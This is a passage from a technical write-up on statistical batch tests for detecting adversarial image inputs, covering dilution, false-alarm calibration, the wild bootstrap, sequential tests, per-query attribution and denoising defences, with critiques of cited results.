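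More queries help only up to a point, because n_eff is always less than the size of the smaller sample. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries increases n_eff only from 33 to 91. Reaching 133 requires a larger reference set; with 1,000 reference images, 154 queries are enough. Reference images are usually easier to collect than suspect queries, so the defender can usually avoid this limit by collecting more of them.

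For VD, dilution has a further effect, because mixing two groups with different centres creates extra spread. The spread of a mixture is

V(Q) = (1 − η)V(P) + ηV(A) + η(1 − η)MMD²(P, A),

where A is the distribution of the adversarial examples and the MMD uses the same kernel and features as V. If the adversarial features are more scattered than the clean ones, the last term strengthens the signal. If they are less scattered, it can cancel the signal. Suppose that V(A) is 0.03 below V(P) and that MMD²(P, A) is 0.06. A half-adversarial batch then has exactly the same expected spread as a clean one, so VD cannot detect the attack at that fraction, although it could detect a fully adversarial batch. PCD has no such cancellation, because it is itself an MMD between distributions of covariance matrices.

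### Detection rates for mixed batches

Zhou and colleagues tested dilution with PGD on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget of 8/255, using 100 reference images and up to 1,000 queries.

| Adversarial fraction | Test | 50 queries | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | USAD | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 10% | MMD-DUAL | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.511 | 0.578 |
| 10% | SAMMD | 0.044 | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
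| 5% | USAD | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 5% | MMD-DUAL | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.056 |
| 2% | USAD | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | USAD | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

When 10% of the queries are adversarial, USAD's power rises from 0.650 in batches of 50 queries to 0.961 in batches of 1,000. SAMMD's power stays near 0.05 at every batch size, which is what a test with no information about the attack would achieve. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE do no better, with rates between 0.038 and 0.072. When only 1% or 2% of the queries are adversarial, no test flags more than about 11% of batches at any size.

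The experiment rounds the number of adversarial images down, so two of the entries for 50 queries are misleading. The 1% batch contains no adversarial images, and its rate of 0.044 is a false-alarm rate. The 5% batch contains two, which is 4%. (The rates for SAMMD and MMD-DUAL are all multiples of 1/90, so each seems to come from 90 tests rather than the 500 that the paper states. Sampling error could then shift MMD-DUAL's higher rates by about ten percentage points, which is too little to close the gap with USAD at 10%.)

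USAD's results fit the scaling rule well. When η² · n_eff is about 0.2, as with 500 or 1,000 queries of which 5% are adversarial, USAD flags a little under 40% of batches. It flags 65% at 0.33, 84% at 0.5, and 96% at 0.9. If the same pattern held for larger samples, detecting a 2% adversarial fraction 96% of the time would take about 4,500 reference images and 4,500 queries, and a 1% fraction would take about 18,000 of each. These numbers apply only to this attack and network, and a smaller perturbation budget would probably require larger samples.

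At the smaller budget of 4/255, VD on its own was better than USAD at detecting batches that mixed clean and adversarial inputs. In batches of 50 queries, 20% of them adversarial, VD flagged 78% of batches and USAD 35%. PCD flagged 7%, close to the false-alarm rate, so including it in USAD mostly added noise. When 40% of the queries were adversarial, VD flagged nearly every batch, USAD 90% and SAMMD 20%.

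The rows for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE in that experiment may be swapped. For fully adversarial batches of 50, the reported rates are 1.000 for MMDAgg and 0.908 for MMD-FUSE, roughly the reverse of their rates in the batch-size experiment. Neither test's rate exceeds 10% when one query in five is adversarial, so a swap wouldn't affect the ranking at that fraction.

The scaling rule also helps a provider choose its window length. A longer window improves detection if the attacker's share of the traffic stays constant, but it can hide a short burst. Suppose the provider has 1,000 reference images and the attacker sends five adversarial images in a row. In a window of 50 queries, η = 0.1 and n_eff = 48, so η² · n_eff = 0.48. In a window of 500, η falls to 0.01 while n_eff rises only to 333, so the product drops to 0.03. In the experiment at 8/255, USAD flagged about 84% of batches at the first value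 and about 10% at the second. A provider that expects both bursts and steady attacks can run a short and a long window side by side, using a stricter α for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

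## Keeping false alarms at the stated rate

The permutation test is guaranteed to keep false alarms within the stated rate only if clean inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Zhou and colleagues' proof for USAD requires the same condition.

Real traffic often isn't exchangeable, and published checks of the false-alarm rate rarely reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues, for example, ran theirs on random subsets of a fixed collection of test images, and random selection makes the inputs exchangeable whatever the collection contains. A defender learns more by replaying recorded clean traffic in its order of arrival. If the true rate is 5%, replaying 200 separate windows will usually give an estimate between 2% and 8%, and replaying 2,000 will usually narrow that to between 4% and 6%.

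### Near-duplicate queries and video frames

Users resend pictures, take bursts of photographs and upload videos, so a clean batch can contain duplicates or near-duplicates. Suppose a clean batch of 50 queries consists of 25 pictures, each sent twice. Of the 1,225 pairs within the batch, 25 have a similarity of 1. In the earlier example with 64 normally distributed features, two clean images have an average similarity of 0.374, so the duplicates raise the MMD² estimate by 25/1,225 × 0.626 ≈ 0.013. With 50 images in each sample, this increase is five times the estimate's usual standard deviation on clean data. Shuffling separates about half of the duplicates, so the shuffled values don't rise in the same way. By a rough calculation, the test would flag more than nine in ten of these clean batches. Variance discrepancy (VD), the USAD component that compares the spread of the features, would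 flag about a quarter.

False alarms caused by near-duplicate images cluster in windows where a few sources sent most of the queries. The simplest remedy is to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates before testing. The defender should still count the removed images, because attacks such as Square send many variants of one picture to find a change that works.

For video, the defender can treat the clip as the unit and shuffle whole clips instead of frames. The reference set must then consist of clips of the same length, and 10 clips of 5 frames count as a sample of 10 rather than 50.

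Zhou and colleagues tested individual frames. They attacked 65 videos from UCF101, a dataset of human actions, and compared 40 clean frames with 40 adversarial ones in each test. They detected 81.5% of the attacks and report a false-alarm rate of 0.0% on pairs of clean clips. That rate is suspiciously low, because 65 independent comparisons at α = 0.05 would produce no false alarms only 3.6% of the time. Clips of two different people would also set off a frame-level test almost every time, because the frames within each clip are so alike. The clean pairs therefore probably came from closely matched footage, which a provider receiving an unfamiliar video doesn't have.

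### Dependence among adversarial examples

Gao and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are often dependent on one another, which would make the ordinary permutation test invalid. They built two collections of adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. For the first, they ran FGSM on the classifier's training images, so every attacked image had influenced the network used to attack the others. For the second, they ran Square four times on each test image and mixed the results.

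They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel statistic for paired observations. Its true value is zero when the two members of a pair are independent. They computed it between two disjoint random subsets of 500 images and averaged the results of 100 repeats. The table gives the scores in the paper's units.

| Perturbation budget | FGSM on training images | Square, four times per test image |
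|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 2.195 | 2.195 |
| 6/255 | 2.221 | 2.215 |
| 12/255 | 2.307 | 2.295 |
| 20/255 | 2.481 | 2.500 |

The scores rise with the budget, but they are weak evidence of dependence. If the subsets are paired at random, fewer than one pair in 10,000 in the Square collection comes from the same photograph, so shared origins can hardly affect the score. The estimate is also biased, averaging roughly (1 − s)²/n for n independent pairs, where s is the average similarity between two images. That is why clean images don't score zero. With the fixed bandwidths that Gao and colleagues used, anything that moves images further apart lowers s and raises the score.

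Added noise can raise the score by itself because it increases squared distances in proportion to ε², where ε is the perturbation size. The FGSM scores exceed the clean score by 1.2%, 5.1% and 13.0% when ε is 6, 12 and 20 brightness steps, which is close to proportional to ε². The whole increase could therefore come from noise in the images rather than dependence between them.

Gao and colleagues also report that an MMD test with an optimized Gaussian kernel has a false-alarm rate above 5% "within" both collections. In these comparisons, both samples are adversarial and come from the same distribution, so the null hypothesis is true, but no defender would call a rejection a false alarm. In use, the test compares adversarial queries with clean references, and flagging the queries is correct whether or not they depend on one another. Dependence among adversarial examples can change the test's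 power, but only dependence among clean inputs can raise its false-alarm rate.

The reported excess of false alarms is also hard to explain. If both samples were random subsets of one collection, as in the HSIC measurement, they were exchangeable even if items in the collection depended on each other, so a correct permutation test would have kept false alarms at the stated rate. Computing the p-value without adding one to both counts would raise the rate slightly, but a large excess must have some other cause.

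### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap sets a threshold for dependent data without shuffling. It leaves the inputs in their order of arrival and multiplies them by random weights:

1. Compute the biased estimate of MMD² on the two samples.
2. Generate a sequence of weights for the reference set by the rule W_t = e^(−1/l) · W_{t−1} + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · z_t, where W₀ and every z_t are independent standard normal values. Generate a separate sequence for the queries.
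3. Subtract the average weight from each sequence, giving weights wᵢ for the reference inputs and vⱼ for the queries.
4. Recompute the statistic with every kernel value multiplied by the weights of its two inputs:
   (1/n²) Σ wᵢwⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ vᵢvⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ wᵢvⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 R times and count the b results that are at least as large as the observed statistic. The p-value is (1 + b)/(R + 1).

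This formula comes from the paper's proof. The printed algorithm multiplies all four kernel terms by one weight from each sequence, which gives a different distribution.

The method works because the weights in each sample add up to zero, which removes the sample's mean embedding and leaves only random variation around it. Weights j places apart have a correlation of e^(−j/l), so a larger l keeps them similar for longer. If neighbouring queries are near-copies and have similar weights, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. The resampled values then vary as much as the real statistic does, which raises the threshold.

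Gao and colleagues tried eight values of l from 0.1 to 20 and chose 0.2, which brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. At l = 0.2, consecutive weights have a correlation of e^(−5), or 0.007, so they are practically independent and the method gives almost no protection against dependence. The clean images used to choose l were drawn at random, so they gave no reason to pick a larger value. A defender should instead choose l by replaying clean traffic in order.

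The theory covers clean but dependent queries, which is the case that matters to a defender. It requires the dependence to fade faster than the inverse sixth power of the distance between two queries. Its guarantee holds only as the samples grow, so it may fail for small batches. At l = 5, 50 queries give about as much information as five independent ones, and at l = 20 they give little more than one. Removing duplicates is the better remedy for a batch of 50, and the wild bootstrap suits long streams in which dependence fades quickly.

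### An unusual mix of classes

A clean batch can differ from the reference set simply because it contains more cats. Late-layer features make this worse, since the classifier has learned to separate the classes. Suppose that two images have an average feature similarity of 0.7 if they belong to the same class and 0.2 if they don't. The squared MMD between two classes is then 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.0. If every pair of classes is this far apart, the squared MMD caused by the class mix alone is

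½ Σ (q_c − r_c)²,

where q_c and r_c are the shares of class c among the queries and the reference inputs. With ten equally common classes in the reference set, a batch of cats has an MMD² of 0.45. VD reacts as well, because the spread is 0.3 within the batch and 0.75 within the reference set.

An operator can recognize this problem when alarms coincide with unusual counts of predicted labels. The remedy is to match the reference set to the batch:

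1. Classify the queries and count each predicted label.
2. For each label, draw clean images to which the same classifier gives that label, in a fixed ratio such as ten per query.
3. Shuffle only within each predicted label, so that every shuffle preserves the counts.

The third step matters because ordinary shuffles would mix the classes unevenly between the two groups. The shuffled statistics would then be larger than the observed one for reasons unrelated to an attack, and the test would lose power.

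A successful attack remains detectable after matching, just as the sevens labelled as ones remained detectable after sorting by predicted class. But matching hides changes in the label counts, such as a burst of queries that all receive one label, so the defender should monitor those counts separately.

Matching a reference set to a batch by predicted label does not fully match their true classes. Suppose the classifier labels 5% of dogs as cats and 5% of cats as dogs. If the two animals are equally common in the reference pool, 5% of its images labelled "cat" are dogs. If dogs are nine times as common as cats in the incoming data, that share rises to 32%, so a clean batch still differs from its matched reference set. Adjusting the mix of true classes in the reference pool reduces this error if the defender can estimate the class proportions in the incoming data.

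### Harmless shifts

Images also change for reasons unrelated to class or attack, as the large energy distance of blurred digits showed. Zhou and colleagues measured how often such changes cause false alarms, using CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10. They compared each of 30 reference sets of 100 images with 100 batches of 50 images. At α = 0.05, PCD, the component of USAD that measures the response to noise, flagged 7.77% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches, and VD flagged 9.75%. Both flagged every batch of PGD images at ε = 4/255.

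They then raised the thresholds until a chosen share of the CIFAR-10.1 batches set off the test.

| False-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1 | PGD batches detected by PCD | PGD batches detected by VD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| 3% | 99.90% | 100.00% |
| 5% | 99.93% | 100.00% |

The higher thresholds barely reduce detection here because every image in the PGD batches is adversarial and the perturbation budget is large enough to make detection easy. They would reduce it more at a budget of 1/255, or with one adversarial query in ten, where even the ordinary threshold misses many attacks. The experiment also measured false alarms on the same harmless shift that it used to set the thresholds. Thresholds calibrated on last winter's photographs are not guaranteed to keep the stated false-alarm rate on photographs from a new model of phone.

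Larger batches make the test more likely to flag harmless shifts. In the 64-feature example, suppose a change of camera produces an MMD² of 0.001. With 50 images in each sample, this is 0.4 times the standard deviation of the estimate on clean data. With 1,000 images in each, it is 7.6 times the standard deviation, and the test will flag nearly every batch. The distributions do differ, but the operator would accept the difference.

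### Testing for closeness instead of equality

Closeness testing changes the null hypothesis from P = Q to

H₀: D(P, Q) ≤ τ,

where D is a measure of discrepancy and τ is the largest harmless difference the operator will tolerate. A permutation test cannot set the threshold when τ is above zero, because shuffling simulates P = Q exactly.

One alternative uses the approximate normal distribution of the MMD² estimate when P ≠ Q. For samples of size n, the defender flags the batch if

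estimate > τ + z · σ/√n,

where σ/√n is the estimate's standard deviation and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With τ = 0.002 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.010 for 400 images and 0.0036 for 10,000. It approaches τ rather than zero, so a larger batch doesn't turn a tolerable shift into an alarm. The approximation needs large samples and fails when the true discrepancy is close to zero.

For small batches, the defender can calibrate the test on harmless batches, as Zhou and colleagues did. With B harmless batches, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of them whose test statistic is at least as large as the new batch's. Rejecting at 0.01 therefore takes at least 99 harmless batches. The false alarm rate holds if the new batch is exchangeable with them, which requires harmless examples from many days, devices and sources.

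Choosing τ is difficult with the MMD because very different pairs of distributions can have the same value. For example, the MMD² is 0.2 for two widely scattered distributions with an average similarity of 0.1 within each and zero between them, and also for two tight, heavily overlapping distributions with average similarities of 0.9 within each and 0.8 between them. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes a normalized version, NAMMD, that also accounts for the spread of the distributions. NAMMD approaches its maximum of 1 when each distribution is concentrated near a single point and the two points are far apart. The paper's example uses distributions centred at −1,000 and 1,000, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸ and a kernel bandwidth of 1.

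Zhou and colleagues suggest extending VD and PCD to closeness testing but leave a formal procedure to future work. A tolerance on any measure also means that an attacker can avoid detection by keeping changes below it.

### Many windows, one reference set

Even a perfectly calibrated test produces false alarms when a service runs it often. With 20 independent clean windows at α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A service that tests one clean window a minute at the same α runs 1,440 tests a day and should expect 72 false alarms.

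The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. Testing each of 20 windows at 0.0025 keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the windows overlap. Each test then needs at least 399 shuffles. An operator who accepts one false alarm a week from a test run every minute needs α ≈ 0.0001 and at least 9,999 shuffles.

A rule that takes less computation raises an alarm only when two consecutive, non-overlapping windows both give p ≤ 0.05. If the two results are independent, this happens with probability 0.0025 on clean traffic, but a test with 50% power in each window has only 25% power for the pair. The rule also delays detection.

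However, windows that share a reference set are not independent. The permutation guarantee averages over possible reference sets, but a service usually keeps one set for months. Take a VD test with 100 reference images and 50 queries, and treat the estimates of spread as normally distributed. If the reference set's spread matches the true spread of clean images, the test flags about 1.6% of clean batches. If it is two standard deviations off, the test flags about 16% until someone replaces the set. With 1,000 reference images, an error of two standard deviations gives a rate of about 7%. A large reference set therefore makes the false-alarm rate more predictable and also improves power. Before using a reference set, the service should check its false-alarm rate on fresh clean batches.

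### Sequential tests

A defender may want to check the evidence after every query and stop as soon as it is strong enough. With ordinary p-values, each additional check raises the overall false-alarm rate. An anytime-valid test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however often the defender checks.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis:

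1. Start with a wealth of K₀ = 1.
2. Before seeing the next inputs, choose a function f_t with values between 0 and 1 and a stake λ_t between 0 and 1, using only past data. The function should score reference inputs higher than queries. A rescaled version of the MMD's witness function, estimated from past inputs, is a natural choice.
3. Take one fresh reference input x_t and one new query y_t, and update the wealth to K_t = K_{t−1} · [1 + λ_t(f_t(x_t) − f_t(y_t))].
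4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

If both inputs come from the same distribution regardless of what came before, the average gain is zero for any choice of function and stake, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Since the wealth is also never negative, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α.

Suppose that f_t equals 1 for 70% of clean inputs and 30% of adversarial ones, and 0 otherwise. If every query is adversarial, the best fixed stake is 0.69, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 20 queries. If one query in ten is adversarial, the best stake is 0.09, and an alarm takes about 1,600 queries. Dilution therefore affects a sequential test nearly as much as a batch test, which needs about 100 times the effective sample size when the adversarial fraction drops tenfold.

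The method also uses one fresh reference input per query. Reusing old ones would break the guarantee, because the defender chose f_t after seeing them. If the wealth falls to 0.1 during a long clean period, it must grow 200-fold to reach 20 once an attack begins. Restarting the test each day prevents this, but each restart is a new test, so α must be divided among the tests.

Sequential testing corrects only for checking the data repeatedly. If a clean user sends near-duplicates, past queries help predict the next one, and the test's betting wealth can grow without an attack. A harmless change of camera also makes it grow, so the defender still has to remove duplicates and keep the reference inputs representative.

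## From a flagged batch to single inputs

An alarm means a window of queries probably differs from the reference set. An operator who wants to reject the adversarial queries and answer the clean ones also has to know which are which. A batch test helps little with this, because a difference that is obvious over 100 queries can be almost undetectable in any one of them.

### How evidence adds up over a batch

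Suppose a detector gives each input a score. Scores for clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises scores by 0.3. If the defender accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, and only 9% of adversarial inputs score above it.

If the defender averages the scores of 100 independent inputs, the average over a clean batch has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the 5% threshold falls to 0.1645. The average over an adversarial batch centres on 0.3 and exceeds the threshold 91% of the time. To catch 91% of single inputs at the same false-alarm rate, the defender would need a score that the attack shifts by 3 instead of 0.3.

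For a batch of m adversarial inputs, the detection rate in this example is

power = Φ(0.3√m − 1.645),

with Φ as in the earlier formula for power. The gain depends on every input pushing the average the same way. If only 10 of the 100 inputs are adversarial, the average moves by 0.03, and the test flags the batch about 9% of the time, no more often than the detector flags a single adversarial input.

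The same thing happens when the attack changes the spread of the features. In the earlier example with 64 features, the difference in spread was five times its usual error when each sample had 50 images. For a single image, the best available score is its squared distance from the centre of the clean features, which detects only 29% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### A limit for every detector

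Moving the threshold does not get around the problem. Whatever rule a detector uses, it flags some set of scores, B. Its detection rate is the probability of B under the adversarial distribution, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of B under the clean one. The difference between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance,

TV = max over all sets B of |P(B) − A(B)|,

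where P and A are now the distributions of clean and adversarial scores. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

With a shift of 0.3, the distance is 0.12. A threshold of 0.15 achieves this difference between the flagging rates, but it flags 56% of adversarial inputs and 44% of clean ones, which is too inaccurate to be useful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the distance limits the detection rate to at most 17%, and the best achievable rate is the 9% given earlier.

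The same limit applies to a batch test if we treat the whole batch as one observation. The last column of the table gives the distance between a clean batch and a fully adversarial one.

| Inputs in the batch | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 25 | 44% | 0.55 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.87 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 0.997 |

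For any two different distributions, this distance tends to 1 as the batch grows. Suppose some range of scores contains 10% of clean inputs and 12% of adversarial ones. In a very large batch, the share of inputs in that range will be close to either 10% or 12%, so a cut-off at 11% will almost always classify the batch correctly. A batch test can therefore be consistent even when the distributions of single inputs overlap almost completely.

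Perfect detection of single inputs requires a distance of exactly 1 between clean and adversarial data. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two are not that far apart, which makes perfect single-input detection difficult in general.

A good batch result guarantees only a little about how well single inputs can be detected. If the total variation distance between clean and adversarial inputs is t for single inputs, and the inputs are independent, the distance for batches of m is at most 1 − (1 − t)^m. Zhou and colleagues' USAD test flagged every batch of ten PGD images at a budget of 4/255. Taken at face value, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, that result requires t to be at least 0.26, so some single-input detector must have a detection rate at least 26 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With batches of 50, the same result would only require t to be at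 least 0.06.

The limit comes from the score, so a different score computed from the same images may separate adversarial from clean images better, but the defender may not be able to find one.

### A batch of one

One candidate is the batch test itself, run on a single query. The unbiased estimate of MMD² is undefined for one query, but the biased estimate still works. With a Gaussian kernel it becomes

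MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + 1 − 2 × (average similarity of the query to the reference set).

Only the last term depends on the query. The statistic is now an outlier score that rises as the query becomes less similar to the reference inputs. Variance discrepancy (VD), the part of USAD that compares the spread of the features, cannot be computed for a single query because there is no other query to compare it with.

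The permutation test also becomes simpler. Only n + 1 pooled inputs could be labeled the query, so the p-value is the share of them that are at least as unusual as the real query, including the query itself. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With the earlier reference set {0, 1, 2, 3}, queries of 7 and 7,000 both give p = 1/5. Rejecting at 0.05 requires at least 19 reference inputs, and rejecting at 0.01 requires at least 99.

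The false-alarm guarantee still holds for a single input tested by its rank, because a clean query is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 inputs. Testing in batches increases power but gives no better control of the false-alarm rate, although Zhang and colleagues describe that control as a main benefit of batches.

The test lacks power on a single image, especially in pixel space. In the earlier example with 3,072 pixel values per image, two unrelated images typically have a similarity of 0.135. If an attack changes every value by 8/255 in a direction unrelated to the differences between images, the altered image's similarity to the others falls to 0.132. A clean image whose squared distances to the others are 10% larger than usual has a similarity of 0.111, so it looks far more suspicious than the adversarial one.

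Grosse and colleagues tried this approach. In a footnote, they list a kernel two-sample test with a single sample, Tukey's test for outliers, and several rules based on thresholds and quartiles of different distances and kernels. Many of these methods could not give confident results on high-dimensional data, so the team instead trained the classifier to recognize adversarial inputs as an extra class.

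### What the classifier's mistakes prove

The extra class was based on the earlier argument that adversarial examples must differ from the classifier's training data, because the classifier mislabels them. Grosse and colleagues add that adversarial examples are still consistent with the real distribution of their class, since an altered picture of a seven is still a seven. They conclude that an arms race between attackers and defenders is not inevitable.

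We can put a number on the difference. Let e be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs, and let s be the share of the attacker's inputs that it mislabels. The set of mislabelled images has probability e under the clean distribution and s under the adversarial one, so

TV ≥ s − e.

For the earlier CIFAR-10 classifier and an attack that always succeeds, the total variation distance is at least 1 − 0.085 = 0.915. Zhang and colleagues prove a looser bound for two-class problems, where the error rate on adversarial data is at most the clean error rate plus twice this distance.

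This guarantee depends on how often the attack succeeds. If only half of the attacker's images fool the classifier, the guaranteed distance drops to 0.415. If the classifier is as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, the argument gives no guarantee.

It also requires each input to have a single true label. For example, if every image in a set of scrawled digits is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, a classifier that always answers "1" is wrong half the time. An attacker who submits only the digits whose writers meant a 7 makes the classifier wrong every time, yet the submitted images have exactly the same distribution as the rest. Most photographs of cats and dogs are not this ambiguous, so the condition is reasonable for ordinary image data.

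When both conditions hold, the conclusion is far stronger than a batch test requires. A distance of 0.915 means that a nearly perfect single-input detector exists. It flags every image that the classifier misclassifies, including all successful adversarial examples but only 8.5% of clean images.

But the defender doesn't have the true labels, and anyone who could compute them for every image would already have a correct classifier and wouldn't need to detect attacks on a worse one. Using a second, imperfect classifier has the same problem. Suppose it labels 95% of clean images and 95% of adversarial images correctly, and the defender flags every image on which the two classifiers disagree. This catches at least 95% of successful attacks and flags at most 13.5% of clean images. But the defender lacked a classifier this accurate on adversarial images to begin with, and a defender who had one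 should use it in place of the first. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a general link of this kind: a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, though the resulting classifier is computationally inefficient.

The detector is more practical for vetting training data, because this data usually comes with labels. A team can run its current classifier on a supplier's batch and inspect the images where the prediction and the supplied label disagree. This works only if the attack fools that classifier and the supplier labeled the images honestly.

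Without labels, the argument gives no reason to expect a visible trace anywhere else. The Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 changed images so little that, under the earlier assumptions about bandwidth, the squared MMD between clean and altered images in pixel space could not exceed about 0.0004. Yet the total variation distance was at least 0.915 if every altered image fooled the classifier. A successful adversarial example gets a wrong label by definition, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that other properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic were not.

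The same gap weakens an argument by Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that their inequality helps explain why batch tests resist attackers who know about them, because an attacker must bring the two distributions closer together to avoid detection, which also limits the damage. This is true of the total variation distance, but that distance is very hard to estimate from samples, so their detector uses the MMD instead. An attacker can make the MMD tiny while still fooling the classifier every time.

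### When most flags are false

Even a good single-input detector can flag mostly clean inputs when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000 queries, 10 of them adversarial, and runs a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector will flag about 50 of the 990 clean queries. If it catches 9% of adversarial inputs, like the detector at the start of this section, it will also flag about one adversarial query. If it catches all ten, about five flags in six will still be false. For half of the flags to be correct at a detection rate of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

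A batch test can narrow the search. Zhou and colleagues recommend running it first and using a single-input detector only on the windows it flags. Suppose the 1,000 queries are divided into 20 windows of 50, and all ten adversarial queries fall into the same window. Suppose also that the single-input detector catches 90% of adversarial queries at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the earlier experiment with PGD at 4/255, VD flagged 78% of batches that were 20% adversarial, as this window is.

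| Procedure | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-input detector on all 1,000 queries | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Single-input detector on flagged windows only | 7 | 4 | 64% |

Running the batch test first removes more than 90% of the false flags and loses about two correct flags. The calculation assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both use the same features, a clean window that sets off the batch test probably contains unusual images, and the second detector will flag more than 5% of them.

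The benefit also depends on the attacker's queries arriving together. If the ten queries are spread over ten windows, each window is only 2% adversarial, and the batch test will miss most of them.

### Ranking the queries in a flagged batch

Instead of running a separate detector, the operator can look at which queries raised the test statistic the most. Zhou and colleagues show how to divide both parts of USAD into contributions from single queries. For VD with a Gaussian kernel, the contribution of query j comes to

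(1/m) · (V_batch − V_ref) · (u_j − V_ref).

V_batch and V_ref are the estimated spreads of the query batch and the reference set, and u_j is one minus the average similarity between the features of query j and those of the other queries. The contributions add up to the VD statistic.

The sign of the first bracket determines whether the ranking starts with the most isolated queries, as it does when the batch is more scattered than the reference set, or with the most typical ones, as it does when the batch is less scattered. An operator who always picked the most isolated queries would therefore check the wrong ones whenever an attack makes the features less scattered.

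For perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), the part of USAD that measures how an image's features respond to added noise, the contribution is

(1/m) · (a − 2r_j + q_j).

Here a is the average similarity within the reference set, r_j is query j's average similarity to the reference inputs, and q_j is its average similarity to the other queries. All three measure similarity between covariance matrices, not images. Since a is the same for every query, a query ranks high when it responds to noise like the other queries and unlike the clean references. The operator can combine the two sets of contributions with the weights USAD already uses for its two statistics.

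In the 64-feature example, suppose a batch of 50 contains ten adversarial images and is more scattered than the reference set. An adversarial image then ranks above a randomly chosen clean one about 77% of the time. The ten highest-ranked images include about five of the adversarial ones, compared with two in a random selection of ten. This ranking is useful for deciding which images to inspect first, but blocking the top ten would block about five clean queries and let about five attacks through.

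Zhou and colleagues give guarantees only for the batch and leave a formal analysis of single queries to future work. Some query will also always rank highest, even when the alarm is false and every query in the batch is clean.

Removing the highest-ranked queries one at a time until the test stops rejecting does not show that the remaining queries are clean. Removing the queries that contribute most lowers the statistic whether or not they are adversarial, and each removal also weakens the test by making the batch smaller. The test may therefore stop rejecting while several adversarial queries remain.

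### Discarding, slowing down and inspecting

Several responses don't require the operator to know which queries are adversarial. The simplest is to discard the whole batch, but if ten of 50 queries are adversarial, the operator also throws away 40 clean ones. With α = 0.05, the service also discards about 50 of every 1,000 clean queries when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues point out that losing clean inputs is a particular problem where data are scarce, as with medical images of rare diseases.

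Slowing down the source of the queries does less harm after a false alarm, because users still get their answers, just later. It suits windows that hold a single account's queries, and attacks such as Square that need many queries. It does little against an attacker who prepared the images in advance on another model and needs to send each only once. In a window shared by many accounts, it also slows down innocent users.

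A person can inspect the flagged batch by comparing each image with the label that the classifier gave it, and so supply the true label that the nearly perfect detector needed. Looking for the perturbation itself is usually hopeless, since a change of a few brightness steps is hard to see. With ten adversarial and 40 clean images, and a classifier that is wrong about 8.5% of clean images, the inspector will find about 13 wrong labels. About three of these will be ordinary mistakes, which are also worth correcting. The batch test makes inspection practical because 50 images take only a few minutes to check, whereas checking every query that a large service receives would be impossible.

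### Cleaning the whole batch

Another option is to try to remove the perturbation from every image in a flagged batch and then classify them all. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) propose such a defence, distributional-discrepancy-based adversarial defence (DAD), in *One Stone, Two Birds*. The figures below come from *DDAD*, the preprint of the same work.

Training has two stages, and the classifier itself stays unchanged:

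1. Train an MMD kernel on clean and adversarial images, as in SAMMD.
2. Train a denoiser, a neural network that takes an image and returns a cleaned version of it. The training images are adversarial examples with added Gaussian noise. The denoiser learns to minimize the MMD between its output and clean images, plus a small penalty when the classifier mislabels the output.

The penalty matters because the MMD compares only whole distributions. A denoiser trained on the MMD alone could turn images of cats into realistic images of dogs, and dogs into cats, without increasing its loss.

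In use, the defence compares each batch of 100 queries with clean images held out from training. If the MMD is below a fixed threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, every image in it passes through the denoiser first.

Zhang and colleagues compared the defence with adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and with purification, which uses a generative model to clean every image before classification. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-1K. For each rival approach, it shows the method that did best on attacked images.

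| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet-1K, clean | ImageNet-1K, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 94.2 | 67.5 | 78.6 | 53.9 |
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 35.0 |
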